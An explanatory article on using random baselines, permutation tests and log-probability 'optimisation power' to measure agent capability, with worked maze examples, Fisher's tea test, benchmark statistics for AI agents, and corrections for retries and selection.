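# Random baselines and permutation tests as measures of agent capability

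## What it means to score better than a random strategy

A random baseline is the result that a player gets on a task by acting at random. Researchers use such baselines to judge agents, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a result, from a game-playing program to a person. A high score means little by itself, because on some tasks everyone scores highly, so it helps to know how often a random player would do as well. A score that a random player would match half the time is little evidence of ability, but luck is a poor explanation for a score that a random player would match once in a billion attempts. Statisticians have reasoned this way since at least the 1930s. Permutation tests, which compare a result with the results of reshuffled data, use similar reasoning. Later work on artificial intelligence proposed the same probability as a measure of ability.

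An agent walks once through a maze in which the path splits left or right three times, leading to eight possible exits. Each exit is worth a different whole number of points, from 1 to 8, and the agent comes out at the one worth 7. A random strategy that tosses a fair coin at every fork would reach each exit with probability 1/8. Two exits are worth at least 7 points, so the random strategy does at least as well as the agent with probability 2/8, or one time in four.

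A *strategy* is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Papers on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error, call it a policy. In the maze, a strategy specifies how to choose a turn at each of the seven forks a walker might reach. Tossing a coin at every fork is a random strategy. The *score* is the number the task assigns to the outcome, and higher scores are better. The *reference distribution* is the distribution of scores that the chosen random strategies produce. In the maze, it gives each whole number from 1 to 8 a probability of 1/8.

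The agent's *rank* is its place in that distribution, counted from the top, which here is second of eight. Rank doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. If the best exit gave 8,000 points instead of 8, the agent would have fallen much further short of the best score but would still rank second.

The *tail probability* is the true probability that a random strategy scores at least as well as the agent did:

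P(S_random ≥ s_agent)

S is the random strategy's score, which varies from one attempt to the next, and s_agent is the score the agent actually got. The tail probability is the sum of the probabilities of all outcomes that score at least s_agent, here 1/8 + 1/8. When the outcomes are equally likely and no two score the same, this sum equals the rank of the agent's outcome divided by the number of outcomes. With a biased coin, the exits would no longer be equally likely, and only the sum would give the right answer.

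A *p-value* is the same probability used in a test. It is the probability of a score at least this good if the agent were no different from random. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), published for the American Statistical Association, informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than its observed value. In the maze, the model is the coin-tosser, the summary is the score, and the p-value is 0.25. The maze, the coin and the number 7 determine the tail probability, which the tester can compute exactly by counting the exits. Most real tasks don't allow such a count, so the tester's p-value is usually an estimate.

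### Why equal and better scores both count

The calculation includes the 8-point exit, which the agent never reached, because the probability of the exact outcome doesn't distinguish a good result from a bad one. The coin-tosser reaches the 7-point exit and the 1-point exit with the same probability, 1/8. In a maze with a million equally likely exits, every result, including the worst, would have a probability of one in a million.

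*Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher 1956, first published in 1935) describes a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She gets eight cups in random order, knows that there are four of each kind, and has to sort them into two sets of four. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so someone guessing has a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly. Suppose she gets three of each kind right and one wrong. Sixteen of the 70 choices give that result and one gives a perfect score, so someone guessing would do at least as well 17 times in 70, or about 24 per cent of the time. Fisher would not count that result as evidence of skill.

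Fisher then supposes the probabilities were swapped, so that three right had a 1 in 70 chance and four right had 16 in 70. Three right would be rare but not impressive, because guessing would often do better.

Leaving out the agent's own score would cause a different problem by making false alarms too frequent. Suppose a tester counted only strictly better scores and declared an agent better than random whenever the resulting fraction was 1/8 or less. A coin-tosser would pass at the best exit, where the fraction is 0, and at the second best, where it is 1/8, so it would pass two times in eight. If the tester instead counts scores at least as good as the agent's, a coin-tosser passes only at the best exit, and the false-alarm rate is 1/8, the same as the threshold.

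Ties follow the same rule. If three exits were worth 7 points and one was worth 8, an agent that left by any of the three would have a tail probability of 4/8, because all the tied exits count along with the better one. *Another Look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2020) gives the general formula for an exact p-value: the number of arrangements whose test statistic is at least as large as the observed one, divided by the total number of arrangements. Counting ties is cautious, and it leaves few possible p-values. In the tea experiment the p-value can only be 1/70, 17/70, 53/70, 69/70 or 1, so a tester willing to accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm runs only a 1.4 per cent risk.

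### Fisher's tests and random play

The tea experiment works because the experimenter uses cards, dice or a table of random numbers to set the order of the cups, so that each of the 70 possible arrangements is equally likely. If the woman cannot taste the difference, her chance of a perfect match is 1 in 70, even if she favours some patterns over others. That chance could rise if the cups also differed in some other way. In Fisher's example, all the milk-first cups have sugar in them and the others have none. She would then probably sort by sweetness and get everything right or everything wrong, so her chance of a perfect result would be 35 in 70.

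A second test from the same 1935 book applies the idea to measurements. *The origin of randomization*, a history on the website of Cambridge's Statistical Laboratory, works through the arithmetic. Fisher had differences from fifteen pairs, which added up to 314, and asked what totals were possible if chance alone had decided the sign of each difference. Fifteen signs can be combined in 2^15, or 32,768, ways, and 863 of them give a total of at least 314. Doubling that share to count equally large totals in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.053, very close to the result of the standard test that assumes a bell-shaped distribution.

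Other statisticians, including Pitman and Welch in 1937, soon extended the method. Fisher does not deserve all the credit, since Eden and Yates had already used random shuffling in 1933, as Hemerik (2023) points out in *On the term "randomization test"*. Hemerik traces the name "randomization test" to a 1937 paper by Egon Pearson and "permutation test" to 1952. Many authors treat the two names as synonyms, but Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *What is a randomization test?*, distinguish randomisation, the physical act of assigning treatments at random, from permutation, a step in computing the p-value. They also cite Onghena's argument that Fisher did not embrace the randomisation model in the 1935 chapter and should not get the credit for discovering the test.

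For agents, it is useful to distinguish tests by where their reference distribution comes from. A permutation test builds it by reshuffling labels or assignments in data already collected. For example, given twenty scores from each of two programs, a tester can repeatedly shuffle the programs' names among the forty scores and see how often the gap between the averages is at least as large as the real one. A random-play test builds its reference distribution by running random strategies on the task itself, as in the maze example.

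A small p-value against random play is evidence that an agent differs from a coin-tosser, but not that it is skilled at finding prizes. In the tea experiment the order of the cups is random, so the woman's guessing habits don't affect her chance of success if she can't taste the difference. In random play the maze stays fixed, and only the imaginary coin-tosser's moves are random. An agent that knows nothing and always turns left may reach a good exit on every visit because the left turns happen to lead there, and enough visits will make its p-value tiny. Reshuffling the prizes among the exits before each visit would solve this problem, as randomizing the cups does in Fisher's experiment. Any walker that can't tell where the prizes are would then have a one-in-four chance of reaching one of the two best exits, whatever its habits.

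### Three questions about the agent

Someone who compares an agent with random play may want to know whether the agent differs from random at all, how large the difference is, or how capable the agent is. These questions are easy to confuse.

Statisticians designed the significance test to find out whether there is any difference at all. By the usual convention, which Fisher describes, experimenters ignore results that chance would produce more than 5 per cent of the time, so they would ignore a single walk through the maze with a p-value of 0.25. A p-value measures how compatible the data are with a hypothesis, not how probable the hypothesis is. Wasserstein and Lazar list confusing the two as a common mistake, which here would mean reading 0.25 as a 25 per cent chance that the agent was tossing coins. To calculate that chance, one would also need to know how common coin-tossers are among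 the agents that walk through the maze, and how often the other agents reach the good exits.

The p-value alone doesn't measure how far an agent is above random, because it also depends on the amount of data. If the agent takes the second-best exit in each of ten such mazes, a random strategy would have matched or beaten it in all ten with probability (1/4)^10, which is less than one in a million. The evidence that the agent is better than random was weak after one maze and is overwhelming after ten, but the size of its advantage is the same.

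In the 1880s the French physician Charles Richet tested for telepathy by having one person concentrate on a playing card while another guessed its suit. *The origin of randomization* reports 789 correct guesses in 2,927, compared with about 732 expected by chance. The two-sided p-value is about 0.015, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold, but the success rate was only 27 per cent instead of 25. Even if the experiment had no flaws, the p-value would not measure the strength of any telepathic ability.

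The p-value can also change when ability stays the same. A woman who never makes a mistake about tea gets a p-value of 1/20 with six cups, 1/70 with eight and 1/924 with twelve. The *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, from a task force convened in 2019 by the president of the American Statistical Association, defended p-values as valid and important tools. It too described them as assessments of effects relative to sampling variation, which need not match practical significance.

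An agent's score depends on both what it can do and how fully it uses that ability, so beating a random strategy does not measure capability alone. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two with a scale on which 0 is the expected performance of a uniformly random policy and 1 is the performance expected if the agent fully used its capabilities. In one of its examples, the task is to build a tower of blocks to a specific height. A model that measures blocks badly will not build the best tower, but it can still be highly goal-directed if it does its best with the abilities it has. Two agents that score equally far above random may therefore differ in capability, because the weaker one may use its abilities more fully.

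The main question here is whether the same probability can also measure distance from random, or capability. This question is harder than the one Fisher dealt with.

### The size of the target

The proposal to use it that way came from outside statistics. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky (2008) tried to explain what a powerful mind does without relying on the word "intelligence". Yudkowsky starts from the fact that only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a car's atoms would make a vehicle of any kind, so whoever built the car hit a very small target. Yudkowsky measures the target by ranking all possible states according to the agent's preferences, adding up the size of those at least as good as the one that came about, and dividing by the size of the whole space. For the maze, this gives 2/8 again. Taking a logarithm turns the fraction into a number of bits, called optimisation power.

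The recipe measures a set of outcomes, whereas a random-play test runs strategies. The two agree in the maze because the coin-tosser reaches every exit equally often. If the first left turn led straight out, the coin-tosser would leave by that exit half the time, and counting exits would give a different answer from random play.

A fuller version, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), followed in October, and one reader objected to the measure's likeness to a p-value. The reader argued that a tail probability leaves out how likely the result would be if an optimiser were at work. Suppose that every agent able to read a map of the maze goes to the best exit. An agent that comes out at the second best exit then did not read the map, although only a quarter of random walkers would do as well. I think the reader is right about evidence, but applying the argument requires knowing how a skilled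 agent would behave, and the random baseline is appealing because it doesn't require that knowledge.

Yudkowsky distinguished the measure from intelligence. *Optimization* suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used, and a commenter there gave a good reason to do so. If time and number of attempts don't count against an agent, the best method is usually to try everything. For example, an agent that walks all eight routes and then goes back to the best exit has a tail probability of 1/8, the same as one that goes straight there.

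## How the probability is estimated

Testers can count every outcome in the maze, but on tasks where they can't, they estimate the tail probability from a sample, either by running random strategies or by reshuffling scores they already have. The two methods use nearly the same arithmetic but test different hypotheses.

### The two procedures

In a random-play test, the tester fixes the task, the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the random strategy before the agent plays. The choice of random strategy can change the result a great deal. After the agent gets its score, the tester runs the random strategy B times under the same rules and counts the runs, b, that score at least as well. The fraction b/B estimates the tail probability. Suppose a tester who doesn't know what the exits are worth sends 19 coin-tossers through the maze, and five match or beat the agent's 7 points. The estimate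 is 5/19, or about 0.26, and the true value is 0.25.

The hypothesis is that the agent's score is one more draw from the random strategy's distribution. A very small b makes this hard to believe.

*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) describes a permutation test for comparing two reinforcement-learning agents. The tester runs each agent the same number of times and calculates the absolute difference between their average scores. The tester then reshuffles the scores between the agents and recalculates the difference, either for every possible reshuffle or for a large random sample of them. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, whose difference is at least as large as the one observed.

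For example, one agent scores 6, 7 and 8, and the other scores 1, 2 and 3. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six scores to each agent. Two of these, the real assignment and its reverse, give the largest possible difference, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

The permutation test's null hypothesis is that both agents' scores come from the same distribution, so the test doesn't compare either agent with random play. The p-value will usually be large if both agents choose by coin toss, and also if both always take the best exit. A small p-value shows that the agents differ, but both may still be far better than random, or both worse. To compare an agent with random play, the tester has to use a random strategy as the other agent.

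### Exchangeability

Reshuffling the labels is valid only if they carry no information about the scores under the null hypothesis. Statisticians call this condition *exchangeability*, meaning that swapping the scores leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent scores from a single distribution are exchangeable.

Two agents can have the same average score without their scores being exchangeable. For example, one agent might always score 50 while the other scores 0 or 100 with equal probability. The permutation test then no longer guarantees its false-alarm rate for the claim that the averages are equal. Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is exact only for equal distributions, and that for equal averages it holds approximately, given enough runs. They advise testers to plan for at least 30 scores per agent, although their procedure often stops earlier.

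Exchangeability also fails when tasks differ in difficulty and the agents attempted different tasks. The usual remedy is to reshuffle only within a task, or to compare the agents in pairs and flip the sign of each difference at random, as Fisher did with his fifteen pairs. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses sign flips on reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. It tests whether a reward model becomes less confident in the better answer after someone adds typos to the question or translates the answer. The hypothesis is that the average change is zero. That alone doesn't justify flipping signs, because many small losses and a few large gains can average zero, and flipping their signs would produce a different pattern. The paper therefore also assumes that the differences would be just as likely with any of their signs reversed.

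The choice of reshuffles also matters. Using only "balanced" reshuffles, in which each new group gets half of its scores from each agent, makes the observed difference look more unusual than it is, because these reshuffles cancel out differences more thoroughly than chance would. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, trace the problem to the fact that balanced reshuffles don't form a mathematical group, which the test requires. A set of reshuffles is a group if it includes the original order, every reshuffle in it can be undone by one in the set, and doing any two in a row gives a reshuffle that is also in the set.

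Hemerik and Goeman also distinguish permutation tests from Monte Carlo tests, which draw new, independent data from a distribution that the hypothesis specifies. A random-play test is a Monte Carlo test. If the agent is no different from random, its score and the B random scores are B + 1 independent draws from one distribution, so they are exchangeable.

### Why testers add one

If the agent beats all 19 coin-tossers, b/B is zero. Taken literally, that means a random strategy could never do as well, which 19 runs can't establish. The standard remedy is to count the agent's own score as one of the random ones:

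p = (b + 1)/(B + 1)

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why this works. If the agent is no different from random and no two scores tie, the agent's score is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 ranks among itself and the B random scores. At most b random runs beat the agent when it ranks in the top b + 1, which happens with probability (b + 1)/(B + 1). That probability is the p-value, and it is exact for any number of runs. Counting ties against the agent only makes the test more conservative.

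Estimating the probability as b/B, where b is the number of the B random runs that match or beat the agent, gives too many false positives. With 20 random runs and a 5 per cent threshold, an agent passes if at most one run matches or beats it. An agent that acts at random would pass two times in 21, or 9.5 per cent of the time. With (b + 1)/(B + 1), it would pass only by beating all 20 runs, which happens 4.8 per cent of the time.

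The error grows when someone runs many tests. Phipson and Smyth give an example from genetics, in which 30,000 genes are each tested with 1,000 reshuffles. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero. No correction for multiple testing can remove these false alarms, because a p-value of zero stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

The formula is designed to overestimate the tail probability. On average it gives p + (1 − p)/(B + 1), where p is the true value. With 19 runs in the maze, that is about 0.29 instead of 0.25. But if the true tail probability is one in a million, 999 runs will give about 0.001, a thousand times too high. Brainder's *Biased, as it should be* (2013) points out that the bias is largest when permutations are few and the true p-value is small. The post also reports an objection by the statisticians Pesarin and Salmaso that if the hypothesis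 is false, the observed result doesn't come from the reference distribution and so shouldn't be included in it.

That objection matters little for a significance test, which only has to be valid when the null hypothesis is true. It matters more when the aim is to measure a capable agent, since everyone already accepts that the agent isn't random. In that case it is better to report b/B with a margin of error, or an upper bound if b is zero.

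### The resolution limit

The smallest p-value that B random runs can give is 1/(B + 1), the test's *resolution limit*. An agent that beats all 999 random runs gets a p-value of 0.001, or about 10 bits of optimisation power (the negative base-2 logarithm of the p-value). A much better agent would get the same 10 bits. Each further bit takes twice as many runs, so 20 bits takes about a million and 30 bits about a billion.

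B random runs that all fail to match the agent also put an upper bound on the true tail probability, p. The chance that all B runs miss is (1 − p)^B, and the 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 0.05. For large B the bound is very close to 3/B, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a million random runs all miss, then with 95 per cent confidence the tail probability is below about 3 in a million and the agent has at least 18 bits.

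The plus-one formula gives one in a million for the same data, or about 20 bits. This is a correct p-value, because a coin-tosser would beat a million other coin-tossers only about once in a million attempts. But the data can't rule out a true tail probability of 2 in a million, which would still produce no matches about one time in seven, so "at least 18 bits" is the safer claim for a measure of capability.

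Once some random runs match the agent, the precision of the estimate b/B depends on b, the number of matches. When the tail probability is small, the relative error is roughly 1/√b, so a hundred matches give an error of about 10 per cent, or 0.14 bits, and four matches give about 50 per cent. Getting a hundred matches for a one-in-a-million event takes about 100 million runs, unless the tester uses special methods for simulating rare events.

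A small data set also limits how low a permutation test's probability can go, because it has few possible arrangements. With three runs per agent, a test that ignores the sign of the difference can never give a probability below 0.1, however many times the tester reshuffles. Five runs per agent give 252 arrangements, which is enough to go below 0.01. Mathieu and colleagues looked at the reinforcement-learning papers from a major 2022 machine-learning conference and found 18 that used MuJoCo, a popular physics simulator. Eleven of those used only three to five runs.

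### A permutation test on web agents

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) applied a permutation test to AgentRewardBench, a public collection of attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites. Human experts judged whether each attempt succeeded. The data cover 1,302 attempts by four agents, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.3.

Huang shuffled the agents' names among the attempts at each task, 1,000 times. Shuffling within tasks preserves each task's difficulty and the mix of tasks. After each shuffle, Huang recorded the largest gap between any two agents' success rates, giving each group of tasks equal weight.

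The largest real gap was 0.1489, or about 15 percentage points. In 95 per cent of the shuffles, the largest gap was no more than 0.0727. Huang reports a plus-one p-value below 0.001. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/1,001, just under 0.001, and one shuffle with a gap as large as the real one would have doubled it. The reported p-value must therefore be the smallest possible, which means no shuffle matched the real gap.

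This is strong evidence that the four agents are not interchangeable, but it doesn't mean that every agent differs from every other. In a separate analysis, Huang found clear differences in four of the six pairs but could not tell whether the agents in the other two differed. Huang concludes more generally that close leaderboard positions often don't show which agent is better.

The test also depends on who scores the agents. The experts ranked Claude first, while an automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini, ranked GPT-4o first. Because Huang only reshuffled the four agents' results, the p-value doesn't show how any of them compares with an agent that clicks at random.

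### How much an agent's own score varies

So far the agent's score has been a fixed number, but the same agent can score differently each time it runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automatic tests check each solution. They tested three language models, each with two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and instructions) and at two temperatures (settings that control how randomly the model picks its words). They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

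The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations from 0.7 to 1.8 points. One configuration of the DeepSWE-preview model averaged 31.4 per cent, but a tester who ran it once could have reported anything from 28.8 to 32.4. Setting the temperature to zero should in theory remove the randomness, but Qwen3-32B's scores still ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent on one scaffold.

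Small differences early in an attempt can lead to different outcomes. In one example at temperature zero, two attempts at the same problem were identical for the first 93 tokens (word fragments). Then one attempt searched a single file while the other searched a whole directory. The first attempt failed and the second succeeded.

A tail probability based on one run depends partly on the agent's luck. If an agent leaves the maze by the 8-point exit on one walk and the 6-point exit on the next, its tail probability rises from 1/8 to 3/8. Averaging the agent's score over several runs reduces this problem, but the tester must then average the random runs in the same way.

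Suppose an agent walks through the maze ten times and averages 6 points. A coin-tosser who also takes ten walks will average 6 or more only about 2 per cent of the time. Comparing the agent's average with single walks would make the agent look ordinary, because a coin-tosser scores at least 6 points on three walks in eight. Averages vary less than single scores. The standard deviation of a coin-tosser's score is about 2.3 points for one walk and about 0.7 for the average of ten. In general, the standard deviation of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of walks.

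The opposite mistake, ranking a single run against averages of several random runs, overstates the agent's skill. A coin-tosser scores at least 7 points on a quarter of single walks but averages that much over ten walks less than once in a thousand attempts, so a single lucky walk ranked against ten-walk averages would look like extraordinary skill. A mean over n runs should be ranked against random means over n runs on the same tasks. A run on SWE-bench Verified is already an average over 500 problems, so each random run must also cover all 500.

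Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about nine runs per agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two agents at the 5 per cent significance level, assuming a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs per agent, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

### Retries

Agents often get several attempts at a task and keep the best one. If one random attempt matches the agent's score with probability p, it misses with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them matches is

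1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent had k independent attempts, the correct tail probability is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the tail probability for a single attempt. This is roughly kp when kp is small. With 100 attempts, a p of 0.001 becomes 0.095, which lowers the surprisal (−log₂ of the probability) from about 10 bits to 3.4.

The formula also applies to an agent that tries all eight routes through the maze before choosing the best exit. If eight agents each chose a route by coin toss, at least one would find that exit about 66 per cent of the time, so finding it by exhaustive search is weak evidence of capability.

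The probability has to be calculated separately for each task because tasks differ in difficulty. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, on one scaffold, solved 34.4 per cent of problems on an average attempt and 52.9 per cent when it had five attempts at each. Putting 0.344 into the formula would give 88 per cent for five attempts. This is far too high because the model solves some problems nearly every time and others almost never, and retries do little for either kind. Random strategies also succeed more often on some tasks than on others, so putting their average success rate into the formula will overestimate their success with retries.

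### Choosing the best of many

Selection has much the same effect as retrying. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) considers the case where researchers try many prompts on a language model and report the best one. The usual baseline for a yes-or-no task is 50 per cent, the expected accuracy of one random guesser. The paper proposes comparing the best of t prompts with the best of t random guessers. On a task with 100 questions, the best of ten guessers gets 57.5 per cent right on average. The tail probability is 1 − F^t, where F is the chance that one guesser does worse than the prompt. This is the same as the retry formula, since F equals 1 − p.

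The experiments covered six language models and 16 tasks, with up to 200 prompts for each combination. The best prompt beat the ordinary baseline in 255 of the 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22 per cent) it did not beat the stricter one.

If 20 coin-tossers enter a contest and each takes a test with a 5 per cent threshold, at least one will pass about 64 per cent of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of entrants. Each of the 20 would then need a p-value of 0.0025 or less, which requires at least 399 random runs.

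The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the entrants' results are closely related. A permutation test can allow for this by recording the largest gap between any two agents after each reshuffle, as Huang did. If the largest real gap is significant, Mathieu and colleagues also set that pair aside and repeat the test on the remaining pairs.

An outsider may not know how many entrants there were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite a case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before a release and published the best. Variants of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them give fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models would. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, they count as 5 to 19 independent tries, depending on how similar they are. Because outsiders can't see the number tested,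 Yang and Chen calculate how many variants there could have been before a published lead stopped being significant. Most leads they examined were too small to have statistical support even without a correction for selection. This was true of 391 of 394 comparisons between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

Selection also inflates the winner's score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates this inflation by repeatedly drawing a random sample of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranking the models on it, and measuring how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. It then scales the excess down to allow for the sample's smaller size. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models, the two leaders scored 79.2 per cent, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points, more than 7 of the 13 improvements in the top score during 2025.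 Thirteen models at the top had overlapping ranges of plausible ranks. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

Instead of correcting the winner's score for selection, a tester can test the winner again on fresh tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* for systems whose developers tune prompts on benchmark questions. When the tuning ends, they freeze a shortlist of candidates and randomly split a set of questions that the tuning never used. They use one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets, score the weighted candidates on the other part, and average the results over many such splits. In a random-play test, a tester can pick the best entrant on one set of tasks and then compare it with random strategies on another. The p-value from the second set needs no correction for the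 number of entrants, as long as the tester chooses the winner before seeing any scores from that set.

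## Turning the probability into a measure of capability

A tail probability makes an awkward score, because better results give smaller numbers and very good results give numbers with many zeros. Yudkowsky's optimisation power solves both problems by taking the negative base-2 logarithm:

OP = −log₂ P(S_random ≥ s_agent)

The agent that left the maze by the 7-point exit has a tail probability of 1/4, which is 2^−2, so it gets 2 bits. The best exit gives 3 bits, and the worst gives 0 because every random walk does at least that well.

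*Measuring Optimization Power* lets the tester count outcomes or weight them in some other way. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) always weights them by a default distribution, the probabilities they would have if the agent did nothing or took some default action.

### From outcomes to actions

An action can lead to several outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the optimisation power of an action as the average over those outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

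OP(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × OP(outcome)

Suppose an agent follows a smudged map that leads to the best exit half the time and to the worst exit the other half. Its optimisation power is the average of 3 bits and 0 bits, or 1.5 bits.

A coin-tosser averages about 1.09 bits on this scale, not zero, because it reaches each of the eight exits equally often. On a task with a huge number of equally likely outcomes and no ties, random play averages about 1.44 bits. A tester who reports an average should compare it with the average for random play.

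Averaging bits can also favour gambling. An agent that always takes the third-best exit scores 6 points every time, while the agent with the smudged map averages only 4.5. Yet the first agent gets 1.42 bits, slightly fewer than the second, because the logarithm weights rare successes so heavily.

The underlying problem is that optimisation power depends only on the order of the outcomes. Coming second out of three should arguably count for more when second place is almost as good as first. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to account for this with a measure based on each outcome's value above the worst one. The measure uses the share of the default average that comes from outcomes at least as good as the agent's. In the maze, the 7-point exit then scores about 1.1 bits. But the score depends on which outcomes are listed. Adding an unreachable ninth exit with a 1,000-point penalty raises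 the 7-point exit's score to almost 2 bits. The post ends without a satisfactory measure, and later work found that some natural requirements for such a measure conflict.

### Why use a logarithm?

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition. A walker has a probability of 1/2 of reaching the top half of the exits. From the top half, it has a probability of 1/2 of reaching the top quarter, and from there a probability of 1/2 of reaching the best exit. Multiplying these probabilities gives 1/8. Each step halves the set of outcomes that are good enough and adds one bit, for a total of 3 bits.

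Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, show that no other kind of function would do this. They look for a measure of the cost of picking out a target from a larger set, and they require three things of it. The cost must depend only on the target's probability, and must change smoothly with it. Less probable targets must cost more. And narrowing the choice in two stages must cost the same in total as doing it in one. The last requirement means that the cost function f must satisfy

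f(pq) = f(p) + f(q)

A target of probability 1/4 must therefore score twice as high as one of probability 1/2, and a target of probability 1/8 three times as high. Only multiples of −log p meet all the requirements, and the choice of multiple sets the unit. In bits, a target of probability 1/2 scores 1.

This argument is about how much information it takes to pick out a target. It doesn't prove that 20 bits of capability are worth twice as much as 10, and someone who cares about points or money has no reason to think they are.

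Bits also add up across separate tasks. An agent that takes the second-best exit in each of ten mazes gets 2 bits per maze and 20 in total, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a million that a random strategy does at least as well in every maze. Adding bits doesn't work if the comparison uses the total score instead. In two mazes, a random strategy scores at least 7 in both with probability 1/16, which gives 4 bits. It scores at least 14 in total with probability 6/64, because a 6 and an 8 also add up to 14, and this gives only 3.4 bits.

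The total also grows with the amount of work. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states. It scores 3 bits for solving one puzzle and 6 for solving two, although it is no more capable. The average per puzzle is 3 bits in both cases, so it is the more sensible measure of the machine.

### Bits as saved search

The bits also measure how much random search the agent would have needed to get the same result by luck. Suppose a coin-tosser walks through the maze repeatedly until it reaches an exit worth at least 7 points. Each walk succeeds with probability 1/4, so the search takes four walks on average.

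In general, if each independent try succeeds with probability p, the average number of tries is 1/p. The searcher always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p it has to start again, so the average N satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N. Solving this gives N = 1/p. Taking logarithms,

log₂ N = −log₂ p

The right-hand side is the optimisation power. Ortega and colleagues derive the same relationship, and conclude that the difficulty of picking out a target is proportional to the logarithm of the average number of random samples needed to find it. A random searcher would need about a million tries, on average, to reach a 20-bit result.

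This searcher has no memory, so it may repeat itself. A searcher that never repeated a route would need three walks on average to find one of the two best exits, and 4.5 instead of eight to find the best one. The difference is never more than about one bit, so it hardly matters when the target is many bits. A more important assumption is that the searcher recognises a good result. This is true of someone guessing the combination of a safe, because the door opens, but not of someone writing random business plans, who doesn't know which would have worked.

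The search effort also depends on which options the searcher starts with. In Ortega and colleagues' model, the searcher samples only from a reference set, which excludes options it can't reach or already knows are useless. If a walker knows that the best exit is to the left of the first fork, it has four exits to search instead of eight, and the effort needed to find the best one falls from 3 bits to 2.

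Ortega and colleagues extend the idea to agents that only shift the odds. If an agent chooses option x with probability P(x), and would have chosen it with probability Q(x) before thinking, the size of the change is the average of log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) over its choices. For a coin-tosser this is zero, because its odds haven't changed. For an agent that always takes the worst exit it is 3 bits, the same as for one that always takes the best, because the formula measures how far the odds have moved but not in which direction. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat it as a penalty, and model a decision-maker who maximises expected utility (the average value of the results) minus this penalty.

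### Search efficiency

Optimisation power counts the random search that the agent avoided but ignores the search that the agent did. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, include both. They want to compare the intelligence of very different living things, including single cells, and they define search efficiency as

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_blind is the average number of steps, seconds or units of energy that a random walk takes to reach the goal, and τ_agent is the same average for the organism. An organism that does no better than chance has a K of 0, and each extra unit of K means it is ten times more efficient. One unit equals about 3.32 bits.

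If an agent walks straight to one of the two best exits in the maze, it takes one walk where a coin-tosser takes four on average, so K is log₁₀ 4, or about 0.6. In bits, this is 2, the same as the agent's optimisation power. The two measures differ for an agent that tries all eight routes and then goes back to the best exit. Its optimisation power is 3 bits, but its K is slightly below zero because it has taken nine walks, one more than a coin-tosser needs on average.

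Chis-Ciure and Levin's first example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards food by following a chemical signal. They estimate that a random walk to a goal ten cell lengths (100 micrometres) away would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, based on measurements of how fast the cells spread out when they wander at random. They estimate that a cell following the signal takes about 100 seconds. The amoeba is therefore 150 to 200 times more efficient than chance, which gives a K of 2.18 to 2.30, or 7.2 to 7.6 bits. Another common formula for the random walk would halve the walk's estimated time and lower K by one bit.

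The 100-second trip time looks too short. It implies a speed of 60 micrometres a minute, but the paper also reports that the cell pushes out a 3-micrometre extension about every 15 seconds, which suggests a top speed of about 12 micrometres a minute. At that speed the trip would take 500 seconds, and the amoeba would score about 5 bits, which is still far better than chance.

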